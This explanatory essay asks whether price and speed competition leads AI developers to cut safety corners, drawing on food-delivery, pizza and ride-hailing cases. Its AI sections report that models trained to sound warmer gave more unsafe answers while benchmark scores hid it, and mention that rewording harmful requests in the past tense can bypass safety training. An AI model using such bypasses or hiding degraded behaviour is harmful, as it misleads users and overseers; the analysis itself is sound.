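# What hypercompetitive platform markets reveal about safety corner-cutting in AI deployment

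## What are hypercompetitive platform markets, and why compare AI releases with them?

A platform, such as a food-delivery app, ride-hailing app or online marketplace, connects customers with independent sellers or workers and takes a fee on each transaction. A platform market becomes hypercompetitive when customers can easily switch between rivals, and those rivals fight for market share by selling below cost, promising faster service or launching sooner. In several of these markets, consumer safety suffered until a scandal broke or a regulator intervened. Companies that release AI models also compete on price and speed, which raises the question of whether they will treat safety the same way.

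The platform cases are useful partly because they are older. Their harms were small and frequent enough to count, and courts and regulators left records of what the companies knew. Research on AI releases has few such counts or records so far.

### How a platform earns money, and why it gives money away

Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, has the usual sources of income. Its *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports revenue of 260.8 billion yuan (roughly $36 billion) for the division that includes food delivery, hotel bookings and some other local services. About 38% of that came from merchant commissions, 37% from delivery fees, and 20% from online marketing, mostly merchants paying to be more visible in the app.

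The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reports in *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026) that the margin on each order is a few tenths of a yuan, sometimes a few hundredths, so the business is profitable only at enormous volume. On those figures, a hygiene check that added half a yuan to the cost of an order would wipe out the profit on it.

The standard explanation for why a company with margins like that hands out coupons is network effects. Diners prefer the app with more restaurants, restaurants prefer the app with more diners, and couriers go where the orders are, so a platform that gets ahead on one side tends to get ahead on the others. Zhang and Song, writing in the competition-policy magazine ProMarket, say food delivery has the hallmarks of a natural monopoly, a market that one large firm can serve more cheaply than several. A few years of losses can seem worthwhile if the winner may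 end up with the whole market.

China's recent food-delivery price war shows how large those losses can get. In February 2025 JD.com, an online retailer, launched a food-delivery service to compete with Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me. Fortune (2025) reported that by April JD.com had announced more than $1.4 billion in customer discounts and waived commission for some merchants. Zhang and Song put the three companies' combined spending at over 100 billion yuan in two quarters of 2025, and 每日经济新闻 gives a total of more than 200 billion yuan for the whole price war. Meituan went from a profit of 35.8 billion yuan in 2024 to a loss of 23.4 billion in 2025. In the last quarter of 2025 its selling and marketing costs rose 83% from a year earlier, to more than a third of revenue. Meituan attributes the increase mainly to promotions in response to competition.

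The money did move customers. Before JD.com arrived, JPMorgan estimated that Meituan had about 75% of the market and Ele.me 25%. For the end of 2025 Zhang and Song cite estimates of 48% for Meituan, 33% for Ele.me and 19% for JD.com. (These come from different analysts, and 每日经济新闻 has Meituan above half of all orders even at the height of the war, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.)

Market share can move that fast because customers and sellers use several platforms at once, which economists call multi-homing. The apps are free, and a diner can compare two coupons in seconds. A restaurant lists on every app because each one brings in some orders that the others would not, and it owes commission only when it makes a sale. But a customer who came for a coupon can leave for a better one. 每日经济新闻 reports that the subsidies of Meituan's rivals mostly bought cheap orders for tea drinks,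 from people who seldom came back. The article favours Meituan, which is a reason for caution, but weak loyalty is what one would expect when switching is so easy. Weak loyalty is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the market is a natural monopoly. The companies may have been paying for a dominance that multi-homing prevents any of them from achieving.

The Chinese word for this kind of competition is *neijuan*, literally "curling inwards", usually translated as involution. Zhang and Song trace the concept to anthropology and economics, where it described a system that absorbs ever more input and grows more complex without producing any outside gain. The word became popular in China in 2020 to describe competition in which everyone works harder and nobody ends up better off. The government began applying it to price wars in July 2025. A revised law that took effect that October bars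 platforms from forcing sellers to price below cost. In January 2026, Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported an official investigation of the food-delivery platforms over excessive subsidies and price wars. The market has since calmed. Caixin's *美团外卖业务现拐点 收入超预期、利润同比转正* (2026) describes higher average order values and more restrained subsidies in the third quarter of 2026.

Not everyone accepts that the price war was a problem. Zhang and Song point out that diners, couriers and restaurants all gained from the subsidies, and they call the campaign against involution "by nature, anti-competition" because it may protect collusion among incumbents. They add that a firm that can no longer subsidise its prices may lower them by cutting costs instead. They are referring to innovation budgets, but the same reasoning applies to safety budgets. Subsidies paid for by investors don't in themselves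 make food less safe; the danger begins when a company looks for the money elsewhere, such as by cutting spending on safety.

### What counts as cutting a corner

Safety corner-cutting means reducing or skipping a safety measure that the firm knows about and could take, in order to save money or time. For example, a delivery platform cuts corners if its rules require staff to check every restaurant's licence, but managers drop the check so that new restaurants can go live the same day.

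An honest mistake, an unknown risk and a cheaper but equally safe method can all look like corner-cutting from outside. A staff member may check a licence and fail to notice that it is forged. A platform's restaurants may all use a food additive that nobody yet suspects is harmful. A platform that replaces inspectors' visits with an automatic search of the government's licence register may have lost no safety by doing so. Corner-cutting differs from these in what the firm knew and why it acted, which outsiders rarely see. A bad outcome therefore proves little by itself, and internal documents and court findings are important evidence.

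Two features of a product make corner-cutting tempting. One is hidden quality, meaning a property that buyers cannot check before they buy, and often cannot check afterwards. Kitchen hygiene is an example, because someone who orders noodles on a phone never sees the kitchen, and if they fall ill two days later they may not know which meal caused it. Some platform listings, such as those of the ghost vendors with forged licences, had no real kitchen behind them.

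The other is an externality, which here means harm to people outside the transaction. If a courier jumps a red light to meet a delivery deadline and knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian is injured, while the diner still gets dinner on time and the platform still collects its fee.

AI models have both features. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as the originals on standard tests, so a customer comparing scores could not have seen the difference. The report also gives nonconsensual sexual images made with an AI system as an example of an externality. The person shown is usually not the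 system's customer.

### How an AI model gets from training to release

Release here means making a model available to people outside the company that trained it. The usual route, which Bengio and colleagues set out in more detail, goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects and filters a huge body of text, images and other data, then trains a base model on it. This pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
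2. Staff refine the base model in post-training, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. They also train it to refuse harmful requests.
3. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, carry out the safety evaluation: they test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and for harmful behaviour. Part of this is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to get round the model's restrictions.
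4. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a set level. It then adds safeguards to match, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or identity checks on users.
5. It writes a system card, the document that reports the evaluations and safeguards. Some developers call this a model card.
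6. It launches the model, to everyone or to a small group first, and watches for misuse. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, the company can still add restrictions later. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall them.

In practice these steps overlap, and developers go back and forth between training and testing.

Competition on launch dates puts the most pressure on the period between finishing a model and launching it. Pre-training time goes mostly on computation, so skipping safety work would not shorten it by a month. But once the model is finished, a developer can give its testers one week instead of four, publish the system card after launch, or decide that a worrying result does not call for another safeguard. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release,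 a developer's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Safety testing can change what a company does. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But even full testing misses things. Researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. A developer that launched before anyone knew of this trick was running an unknown risk, but it is cutting corners if it now knows of the trick and drops the test for it to save time.

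### Who is competing, and on what

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of ability. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete with them, largely by releasing models whose weights anyone can download. Some companies both run platforms and develop AI. Alibaba owns Ele.me, and Meituan trains its own LongCat models.

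These companies compete first on ability, because many customers want the model that can do the hardest work. They also compete on price, which matters most when several models are good enough for the job. Launch date matters too, since a model that leads in March may be behind by June. Many business customers can use several suppliers at once and move work between them, as with food apps.

AI development is not purely a race, though. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported on December 1, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. This is one company delaying a training run, not a finished product that customers are waiting for, but a firm that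 cared only about being first would not do it.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that rivalry on price and speed lowers safety, which stays low until an outside shock, such as a scandal, a fatal accident or a regulator's order, forces it back up. The reasoning is that a careful firm must immediately charge more or launch later, while its customers cannot see the extra safety and part of the benefit goes to other people. The careful firm loses market share, and its rivals learn not to follow its example. Formal models of racing make this reasoning precise. Zhang and Song cite the legal scholars Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, who call this a race to the bottom, in which each company's interest diverges from society's and no company can ease the competition alone.

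Bengio and colleagues give the closest thing to an official statement of the idea for AI, in a report with contributions from over 100 independent experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries. They write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages relative to those that prioritise development speed", and that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They see similar competitive pressure between countries.

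"May face" describes an incentive but leaves open how often developers give in to it. Bengio and colleagues also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is "limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness".

The platform record can help with the first of these. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the food-delivery price war had already drawn warnings about food safety and drivers' health. But warnings are not findings of harm, and any harm during the price war might have had another cause, such as inspection that was already weak. The hypothesis would be weaker if safety turned out to be no worse where competition was fiercest, or if firms regularly fixed safety problems without being pressured to.

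### When a fix has held

Companies and governments nearly always announce something after a scandal, but a remedy counts as a fix that held only if it passes three tests.

First, it must still be in force. This removes pledges that a company quietly withdrew and rules that a legislature let lapse.

Second, firms must still obey it when competition returns. In Chinese food delivery, keeping a safety rule cost a platform less in the autumn of 2026, when subsidies were restrained, than in the summer of 2025, when platforms were spending heavily on coupons. That a platform follows the rule when subsidies are low is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so in the next price war.

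Third, harm must then fall measurably. This is the hardest test to apply. Harm may fall simply because the price war ended, and reported harm may rise because inspectors have started looking. The best evidence comes from comparing places or companies that adopted the remedy with similar ones that did not. If nobody has made that comparison, people may not know whether a rule works even after it has been in force and obeyed for years.

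## What did price and speed competition do in food delivery?

In July 2025, near the height of China's food-delivery price war, a man in Beijing complained to his local market regulator about a birthday cake. Nine months later, the national regulator fined seven platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan (about $530 million) for letting tens of thousands of sellers with no real premises take orders for food. The case is unusually well documented and clearly shows a safety failure that came to light during the price war, but whether the price war caused the failure is less clear.

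Competition on speed has a longer history. Delivery deadlines mostly endanger riders and other people on the road, rather than the people eating the food, who are the ones at risk from an unchecked kitchen.

### From one cake to 67,000 vendors

The price war escalated in the months before the complaint. Alibaba launched an instant-delivery service, Taobao Flash Buy, in April 2025, two months after JD.com's entry, and in early July it began a 12-month subsidy programme worth 50 billion yuan. Meituan responded with large subsidies and took a record of more than 120 million orders on July 5, according to Yicai's *Meituan Food Sellers Sound Alarm Over Damaging Delivery Price War in China*. Sellers complained that the war had lowered their average order value and wiped out 15% of their income. *Dishing the dirt* (Feng, 2026) describes a case in which Alibaba's app listed a restaurant's dumplings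 at 1.25 yuan, against a normal price of 18. The restaurant's manager said nobody had asked for its consent.

A customer ordered a birthday cake from a shop whose name translates as "Sweet Words Love Letter Cake" and doubted that the fresh flowers stuck straight into it were safe. According to Xinhua's *A Cake Order That Led to a Massive Fine* (2026), the shop claimed online to have 378 branches and more than ten thousand orders a month, and it displayed food business licences. Officers went to more than 20 of its Beijing branches and found that none had a physical shop and that all the licence numbers were forged. Sixth Tone's *China Hits Top Platforms With Record Fine Over Fake Cake Orders* reports that the same was true of all 378 branches, and that one fake licence number appeared ten times in different regions. The platform could have caught this without visiting a kitchen, by searching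 its own records for duplicate licence numbers.

In August 2025 the national regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, took over the case. It brought in more than 200 officers from around the country and eventually ran a separate task force for each of the seven platforms. Officers posed as customers, bought cakes and traced the orders. The scheme worked like this:

1. A ghost vendor opened a shop on a delivery platform, using a forged or borrowed licence and attractive photographs.
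2. A customer ordered a cake and paid the full price.
3. The vendor posted the order on a resale app called Zhuandanbao, where bakers bid for the work.
4. The lowest bidder baked the cake and sent it out. The customer believed that it came from the shop in the listing.

Getting a fake shop past a platform's checks was cheap. Index.vn's *Birthday cake incident triggers penalties totaling 3.597 billion yuan* describes intermediaries who collected personal data, doctored documents and sold a guaranteed pass through the platform's review for a few tens of yuan. Some of the platforms' own moderators colluded with them. In some cases a single person registered more than 570 shops. (Index.vn is a minor Vietnamese site retelling Chinese reports, so these details are less secure than the regulator's own findings.)

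Investigators counted 67,604 ghost vendors and more than 3.6 million cake orders, an average of about 53 per vendor, although Sixth Tone notes that only some of the vendors handled cake orders. Such a low average makes sense if a forged licence costs next to nothing, since a shop then pays for itself after a sale or two. The 3.6 million orders equal only about 3% of those Meituan took on July 5 alone. A problem of that size can go unnoticed in a platform's overall figures, even though it involves millions of orders from kitchens that nobody had checked.

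### Where the customer's 252 yuan went

In one order the regulator published as an example, a customer paid 252.3 yuan (about $37) for a six-inch cake. The ghost vendor put the order up for auction, three bakers bid 100, 90 and 80 yuan, and the lowest bid won. The delivery platform took a 20% service fee, about 50.4 yuan. Subtracting that fee and the winning bid leaves the ghost vendor with 121.9 yuan. After fees, the baker received 76.8 of the 80 yuan.

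| Who received it | Yuan | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost vendor | 121.9 | 48% |
| Baker | 76.8 | 30% |
| Delivery platform | 50.4 | 20% |
| Fees deducted from the baker's bid | 3.2 | 1% |

These figures come from Index.vn, and they add up to the price of the cake. Other accounts differ slightly. *‘Ghost Shops’ Land Pinduoduo, Other Chinese E-Commerce Giants With Over USD500 Million* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Zhuandanbao took 55 yuan in service fees and leaves out the platform's cut. Since Sixth Tone describes Zhuandanbao's fee as small, the 55 yuan is probably the platform's fee plus Zhuandanbao's, rounded.

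Index.vn puts the ingredients for a cake like this at about 60 yuan. That left the baker less than 17 yuan for wages, rent, electricity and profit, and an obvious reason to use cheaper cream. If the customer had bought directly from the baker through the same platform at the same price, the baker would have kept about 202 yuan. The customer paid enough for a good cake, but almost half of the money went to a vendor that neither made nor handled it.

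Nobody in this chain could make more money by checking the kitchen. A baker who spent an extra 15 yuan on hygiene would have had to bid 95 and would have lost the auction. The customer never learned the baker's name, so a clean kitchen would not have brought in repeat business either. The ghost vendor could have paid 20 yuan more per order for the baker who bid 100, hoping for a better cake, but the customer might not have noticed the difference. If the vendor received too many complaints, it could open another shop under another name.

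The platform earned its 50.4 yuan whichever baker won the order. If it had turned the ghost vendor away, it would have lost that fee unless the customer picked another cake in the same app, and a rival might have listed the vendor instead. The resale app earned money only when orders changed hands. Only the customer had a reason to pay for an inspection, but the customer did not know that a second kitchen was involved.

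A large enough fine changes this calculation for the platform. If all 3.6 million cakes had cost as much as the one in the example, the platforms would have earned about 180 million yuan in fees on them. The fines were roughly twenty times that. A platform would therefore have expected to profit from ignoring the ghost vendors if it thought the chance of such a penalty was below about one in twenty. This estimate is rough, because many cakes were surely cheaper and ghost vendors may have sold other food too. But before April 2026, a one-in-twenty chance would have seemed high, since China had not imposed a food-safety penalty this large since it amended its food safety law in 2015.

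### What the platforms knew

The regulator found that all seven companies had failed to check food sellers' licences as strictly as the law required. They had also signed cooperation agreements with order-resale apps and taken no action, although they knew or should have known that reselling orders infringed consumers' rights (GMT8 Press translation, *7 e-commerce platforms punished for "ghost delivery" series cases*). Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued administrative penalty decisions* (2026) describes these as data-sharing agreements. Index.vn reports that some platforms also provided a technical connection that let vendors pass on an order with one click.

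"Knew or should have known" is a legal formula that covers negligence as well as knowledge. Some press accounts leave out "should have known". *Seven food platforms penalized 3.6b yuan* (Cheng, 2026), for example, says that the companies knew, which goes slightly further than the published findings. Still, if a company signed an agreement with a resale app or built a connection to it, someone there must have known that orders were being resold. Senior managers could more plausibly have been unaware of the forged licences, which were the work of outsiders and, apparently, a few corrupt moderators.

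Evidence also suggests that at least one company had the right safety measure in its written rules. PDD, which owns the shopping apps Pinduoduo and Temu, received the largest fine. Deep News' *PDD Penalized for "Ghost Takeout" Violations* (2026) reproduces the regulator's decision against the company's food safety director, which lists as evidence PDD's own rules for reviewing food merchants and managing shops' qualifications. This comes close to corner-cutting in the strict sense, since PDD knew of the measure, could have taken it and did not do so properly. However, the decision does not establish that anyone skipped the checks to save money or to sign up sellers faster.

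The companies' behaviour during the investigation suggests that they had something to hide. Sixth Tone reports that some platforms blamed "system upgrades" or a lack of local backups when officers asked for data, and that some encrypted information to conceal violations. At PDD, staff shut a door on an officer who was trying to enter, fracturing the officer's finger and injuring an ankle. During questioning, an employee held up a sheet of paper telling a colleague to stay silent, then ate it when officers noticed. Liu, in *How a crummy cake kicked off a food-delivery crisis in China*, adds that in December the head of security led a group that shoved officers. Days later an executive collapsed during questioning and left in an ambulance, but doctors found nothing seriously wrong.

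By January 2026, more than 100 investigators from several agencies, including the tax authority, had gone to PDD's headquarters in Shanghai, according to Bloomberg's *China Deepens PDD Probe After Fistfights With Regulators* (2026). Few regulators could send that many people to one company. Without these investigators, the platforms might have withheld the relevant data. A researcher at the regulator said that getting through the platforms' "data barriers" had been the hardest part of the case.

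### The April 2026 penalties

On April 17, 2026, the regulator announced fines and confiscations totaling 3.597 billion yuan. PDD had to pay 1.52 billion, Meituan 746 million, JD.com 635 million, and Alibaba's Taobao Flash Buy, formerly Ele.me, 558 million. Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and ByteDance's video app Douyin had to pay the remaining amount, about 140 million. The regulator also barred the platforms from adding cake shops for three to nine months. By then, all seven platforms had removed the ghost vendors and ended their agreements with the resale apps, and they said they accepted the penalties.

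The total fine was so large because the regulator counted each ghost vendor as a separate violation. Chinese law sets the fine for failing to check a seller's licence at 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. One such fine would be trivial for a company of PDD's size, but thousands add up to a significant sum. PDD could still absorb the total, which was about six days' profit, based on the 45.5 billion yuan that Yicai's *China’s PDD Warns of Unsustainable Profit Levels* reports for the first half of 2025.

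The penalties were more serious for the managers. The regulator fined the seven companies' legal representatives and food safety directors a further 19.69 million yuan in total. PDD's food safety director had to pay 2.66 million. The law allows a fine of one to ten times a manager's annual income from the company, so this was at least a year's pay. Que Zibing, a researcher at Renmin University, told Chinese media that, as far as Que knew, regulators had never personally fined the leaders of food-delivery platforms.

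### Did the price war cause it?

Many commentators linked the case to competition between platforms. Caixin's *Sweeping Probe Exposes China’s ‘Ghost Takeout’ Scam* (2026) presents it as a sign of the food-safety risks "fueled by cutthroat competition among e-commerce platforms". Liu likewise describes it as lower prices at the expense of food safety, and quotes a March 2026 commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily* arguing that the price war had forced food businesses to sacrifice quality. Reuters mentioned the price war alongside the fines but did not directly claim that one led to the other.

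These are inferences. The regulator's published findings cover licences, resale agreements and managers' duties, but do not explain why the platforms neglected their checks. A separate official inquiry into competition in food delivery found that many platforms had used their capital to capture market share and had pressured merchants to join subsidy programmes, according to *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (Yin, 2026). Those reported findings do not mention food safety, although an industry analyst hoped that the draft subsidy rules that followed in June would encourage more investment in it.

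The price war doesn't fully explain PDD's case, because PDD mostly stayed out of it. HKUST (2025) noted in June 2025 that PDD had no intention of joining the "instant retail war", and Yicai described its approach as "measured" while Alibaba and Meituan spent heavily. Yet PDD received 42% of the fines. That share overstates its part in the problem, because the regulator cited PDD's obstruction as a reason for the heavier penalty. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page attributes 9,463 ghost vendors to PDD, or 14% of the total. If that figure is right, PDD hosted fewer than its fine suggests, but still thousands more than one would expect if the subsidy war were the only cause.

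The timing also makes it harder to blame the violations simply on the competition that followed JD.com's entry into the market. Sixth Tone says ghost kitchens have long been a problem in China, and the regulator called PDD's violations "prolonged". The cake chain already claimed 378 branches in July 2025, five months after JD.com entered.

The example does not look much like a subsidy war either, since 252 yuan for a small cake is not an absurdly low price. The fierce price competition was between the bakers, in an auction the customer could not see, and it would have squeezed their margins just as much if Meituan had had no rivals.

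But platform rivalry could have done damage in another way, by making each company keen to list as many sellers as possible. The best candidate is JD.com, which was new to food delivery and needed to fill its app quickly, so it had good reason to approve sellers with little checking. Its fine was nearly as large as Meituan's, though it had well under half of Meituan's market share. This comparison is only suggestive, because fines depended partly on how a company behaved, and JD.com's online shop may have listed cake sellers before the food-delivery launch.

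Competition among bakers clearly put pressure on the quality of the cakes, and competition among platforms probably made lax licence checks more attractive. Whether the 2025 price war made matters worse is unproven. A monthly count of new ghost vendors on each platform, starting before February 2025, would do much to settle this, and the investigators had access to the registration records needed for it.

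The amount of harm is also uncertain. The penalties were based on forged licences and unchecked kitchens, not on how many people fell ill. Illnesses would have been hard to count, because someone with food poisoning would have named the shop in the listing, and inspectors would have found nothing at its address.

### Deadlines on the road

The harm from speed competition is easier to see. When a driver runs a red light to deliver a pizza and crashes, there is a police report and sometimes a lawsuit.

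In the 1970s, Domino's began promising customers a free pizza if delivery took more than 30 minutes. In the 1980s it reduced the compensation to $3 off. The company maintained that it saved time by working fast in the kitchen and did not want its drivers to speed. In 1992 it paid $2.8 million to the family of an Indiana woman whom one of its drivers had killed. In December 1993, a St. Louis jury awarded nearly $80 million to Jean Kinder, whom a Domino's driver had injured in 1989 after running a red light. She later settled for about $15 million. Domino's dropped the guarantee within days of the verdict. Its founder, Tom Monaghan, attributed the decision to a public perception of reckless driving, but did not concede that the guarantee had made the driving reckless.

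Neither woman was a Domino's customer waiting for a pizza, so the harm to them was an externality. The drivers bore much of the remaining danger. Competition alone would have been slow to correct this, because the people choosing where to order were not the ones at risk.

Chinese platforms did much the same thing with software that set a time limit for every order. A rider who missed the limit could lose money or receive a worse rating. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), a commentary on platform design and regulation, reports that the average delivery across the industry took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016. It attributes the change to fierce competition and to algorithms that kept shortening the limit toward the fastest times riders could manage.

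The commentary was a response to an investigation published that month by the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, which explained how the limits could tighten without any manager deciding to tighten them. The software estimated how long a trip should take from the times of earlier trips. Riders who were afraid of being late rode the wrong way down one-way streets or ran red lights, and so arrived sooner. The software used their faster times in its next estimate, and the limit fell again. According to *Renwu*, the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 38 in 2018.

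This makes responsibility harder to assign than it was with Domino's, whose executives chose and advertised the guarantee. When software shortens a time limit little by little, based on trips in which riders broke the law, the limit may look like a neutral forecast even to the people who run the software. After the article appeared, Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan said it would give riders eight minutes of flexibility. Critics objected particularly to Ele.me's button because it relied on customers to solve a problem that the platform's own software had created.

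### How strong is the link between time pressure and crashes?

Alarming figures on courier crashes are much easier to find than figures that isolate the effect of a deadline. Sina Online cites 117 road accidents involving parcel and food couriers in Shanghai in 2017, in which 9 people died and 134 were injured. These figures combine parcel and food couriers and do not separate riders from the people they collided with. They also omit the distance couriers covered, so they cannot show whether couriers were more likely to crash per kilometre than other people on electric scooters.

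Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London came closer to answering the question in 2018, with an online survey of more than 200 drivers and riders in Britain's gig economy and several dozen longer interviews. About four in ten of those surveyed had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle, and about one in ten had been in one that injured someone, most often themselves. Many said that time pressure could lead them to speed or run a red light.

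The responses are useful evidence about how riders experience deadlines, and they support the idea that riders suffer more of the injuries than bystanders do. They are weak evidence that time pressure causes crashes. The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, and there was no comparison group of couriers doing the same work without time pressure. People who had been in a crash may also have been more likely to respond.

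Pay, rather than deadlines, may explain why riders rush. Most platform riders are paid per delivery, so they can earn more by hurrying even when there is no deadline. Sina Online says some riders break traffic laws to complete more orders and raise their income. If pay is the main cause, removing every deadline might do little to make riders drive more safely.

Time pressure probably increases crashes, because riders say it makes them ride dangerously. But nobody knows by how much, or how much of the effect would remain if platforms removed the time limits and kept the pay system. A good test would compare crash rates for the same riders under tight and loose time limits, or before and after a platform added several minutes to every delivery. Platforms have the data for this, since they know when each order was due and where the rider's phone was.

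### India's ten-minute promise

Indian companies took the speed race further. Eternal's Blinkit and rivals such as Zepto and Swiggy deliver groceries from small warehouses in residential areas, and they advertised delivery in about ten minutes. The News Minute's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim, other platforms to follow suit?* reports that delivery workers across the country went on strike on December 31, 2025, over low pay, unsafe conditions and strict delivery targets. They said ultra-fast delivery forced them to take risks on the road.

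Deepinder Goyal, then Eternal's chief executive, defended the promise much as Domino's had. He said the speed came from having warehouses close to customers. Staff packed an order in about two and a half minutes, and the rider then covered less than two kilometres in about eight minutes, an average of only 15 kilometres an hour. He also said riders could not see the time promised to the customer.

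The arithmetic is correct and a fair reply to the idea that ten-minute delivery always means dangerous speed, but it describes an average trip. If packing takes three minutes longer than usual, a rider who wants to arrive on time has five minutes for the same two kilometres and must average 24 kilometres an hour, including stops at traffic lights. Whether riders feel obliged to make up the lost time depends on how the platform pays them, rates them and assigns them work. The strikers and Goyal give conflicting accounts of this.

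India's labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, then met the companies, and in January 2026 they assured the government that they would drop the standard ten-minute delivery promise, according to Hindustan Times' *Why govt asked Blinkit, Zepto, other quick-commerce platforms to step back* (2026). Blinkit acted first, changing its slogan from more than 10,000 products in ten minutes to more than 30,000 products with no stated time, according to Onmanorama's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim* (2026). A union of platform workers welcomed the government's decision as an important step towards riders' safety.

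The companies agreed to remove the time commitment from their advertisements and social media posts, but the agreement, as reported, did not cover the software that assigns orders, the minutes a rider has, or the pay per delivery. ThePrint noted at the time that time-bound targets and pressure from algorithms remained widespread across the gig economy.

Neither side's account gave much reason to expect that removing the ten-minute promise would prevent many injuries. If Goyal was right that the promise put no pressure on riders, removing it would not make them safer. Most of the pressure came from targets and pay if the strikers were right, and the new slogan changed neither. The change might help only through customers, who may complain less about a 15-minute delivery if nobody has promised them ten.

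No published figures seem to show whether deliveries slowed or fewer riders crashed after January 2026. Indirect signs suggest that companies kept competing on speed. In June, Bloomberg's *Amazon’s Rapid Delivery Push Triggers $15 Billion Rout for Eternal, Swiggy* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to expand its own ultra-fast service from just over 15 Indian cities to more than 300 cities and towns. In late November, *The price of convenience* (Shriram, 2026) still called the services "ten-minute delivery apps", ten months after the companies agreed to stop advertising them that way.

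Something similar had happened in the United States in 2007, fourteen years after the St. Louis verdict, when Domino's launched an advertising campaign with the slogan "You Got 30 Minutes". The company was again using the half-hour to sell pizza, but it no longer guaranteed the time, so it no longer owed customers a discount when a driver was late.

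## What did the race for riders do to passenger safety in ride-hailing?

A ride-hailing company has to sign up drivers before it can attract passengers, because people give up on an app that makes them wait 20 minutes for a car. Drivers and passengers then attract more of each other, as restaurants and diners do in food delivery, so every check that delays a new driver slows growth. Uber in the United States and DiDi in China both grew fast, and both neglected safety measures that their own staff had recommended or promised. It is harder to establish whether rivals forced them to, since some of the worst failures came after each company had become dominant.

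### What a careful check costs

Most large American cities require taxi drivers to pass a fingerprint check for past convictions. Uber instead searched criminal databases and driving records for an applicant's name, according to *Uber settles driver background-check case for at least $10M* (Pritchard, 2016). A name search can miss someone who applies under a false name. But an applicant can type a name into a phone in seconds, while giving fingerprints or attending an interview requires a trip to an office and perhaps a wait of days or weeks.

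Suppose 1,000 people a month apply to drive in a city, and 200 of them give up when a company asks for fingerprints. Those 200 can sign up with a rival the same afternoon. The careful company has paid for the checks and now has fewer cars, so its passengers will notice longer waits without being able to see the checks that caused them.

DiDi faced the same conflict. Caixin Global's *China’s Didi Faces Reckoning* (2018) points out that being more selective left the company with fewer drivers, and it depended on an enormous fleet to overwhelm its rivals. The manager of a firm that rented cars to DiDi drivers in Beijing estimated that only one in ten had the local household registration that the city required. This suggests that DiDi was not enforcing the rules, though a driver's place of registration is little evidence of whether they are dangerous. Agents in online chat groups sold fake registrations,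 and for 600 to 1,500 yuan they would "whitewash" a driver's record of demerit points.

### What Uber told passengers about its checks

In April 2014 Uber began adding a "safe rides fee" of $1 to each trip, and later raised it to as much as $2.50 in some cities. According to Insurance Journal (2016), Uber said the money covered costs such as background checks, insurance and vehicle checks. Customers sued, arguing that the company had used the fee to advertise an "industry leading" background check that did not include fingerprints. In February 2016 Uber agreed to pay $28.5 million, shared among about 25 million riders. That was about $1.14 each before lawyers' fees, or roughly the fee on a single trip. Uber renamed the charge a "booking fee".

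The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber in 2014, accusing it of falsely claiming that its criminal screening was the most comprehensive available. Uber settled in April 2016 for $25 million, but had to pay only $10 million if it kept to the terms for two years, according to Fortune's *Uber To Pay $25 Million to Settle Accusations It Mislead Customers* (2016). George Gascón, the San Francisco district attorney, described the settlement as a message to companies, particularly start-ups, that they could not ignore consumer-protection laws "in the quest to quickly obtain market share".

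Uber did not admit wrongdoing. KQED reported that both Uber and its smaller rival Lyft, which had settled a similar case, replied that no background check is perfect. That is true, but it does not justify a company telling passengers that its checks are the best. The settlement, as reported, required Uber to describe its checks honestly but did not require it to take fingerprints. At up to $25 million, it was also cheap for Uber, whose valuation rose from $40 billion to $62.5 billion while the case was running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber agrees to settlement of up to $25 million in misleading-advertising suit*.

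This comes close to corner-cutting. Uber knew of a stricter check that its taxi competitors had to pass, used a quicker one, and charged passengers a fee in the name of safety. The case did not establish how many assaults fingerprinting would have prevented. But a New York Times investigation found that Uber had approved drivers with histories of violent felonies whom passengers later accused of sexual assault, according to Dallas Express' *Nearly Every 8 Minutes* (2025).

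### How common are assaults on Uber trips?

Uber's three US safety reports disclose 12,522 serious sexual assaults from 2017 to 2022. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation, used sealed court records to show that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 US trips in the same period, or about one every eight minutes.

The two figures differ so much mainly because Uber tracked 21 categories of sexual misconduct but published numbers for five, including nonconsensual penetration and forced kissing. It left out categories such as masturbation and threats of sexual violence. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, told Steel that the five were the most serious and the least subjective. She said about 75% of the 400,181 reports were "less serious", such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance, and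 that some might be fraudulent attempts to get a refund.

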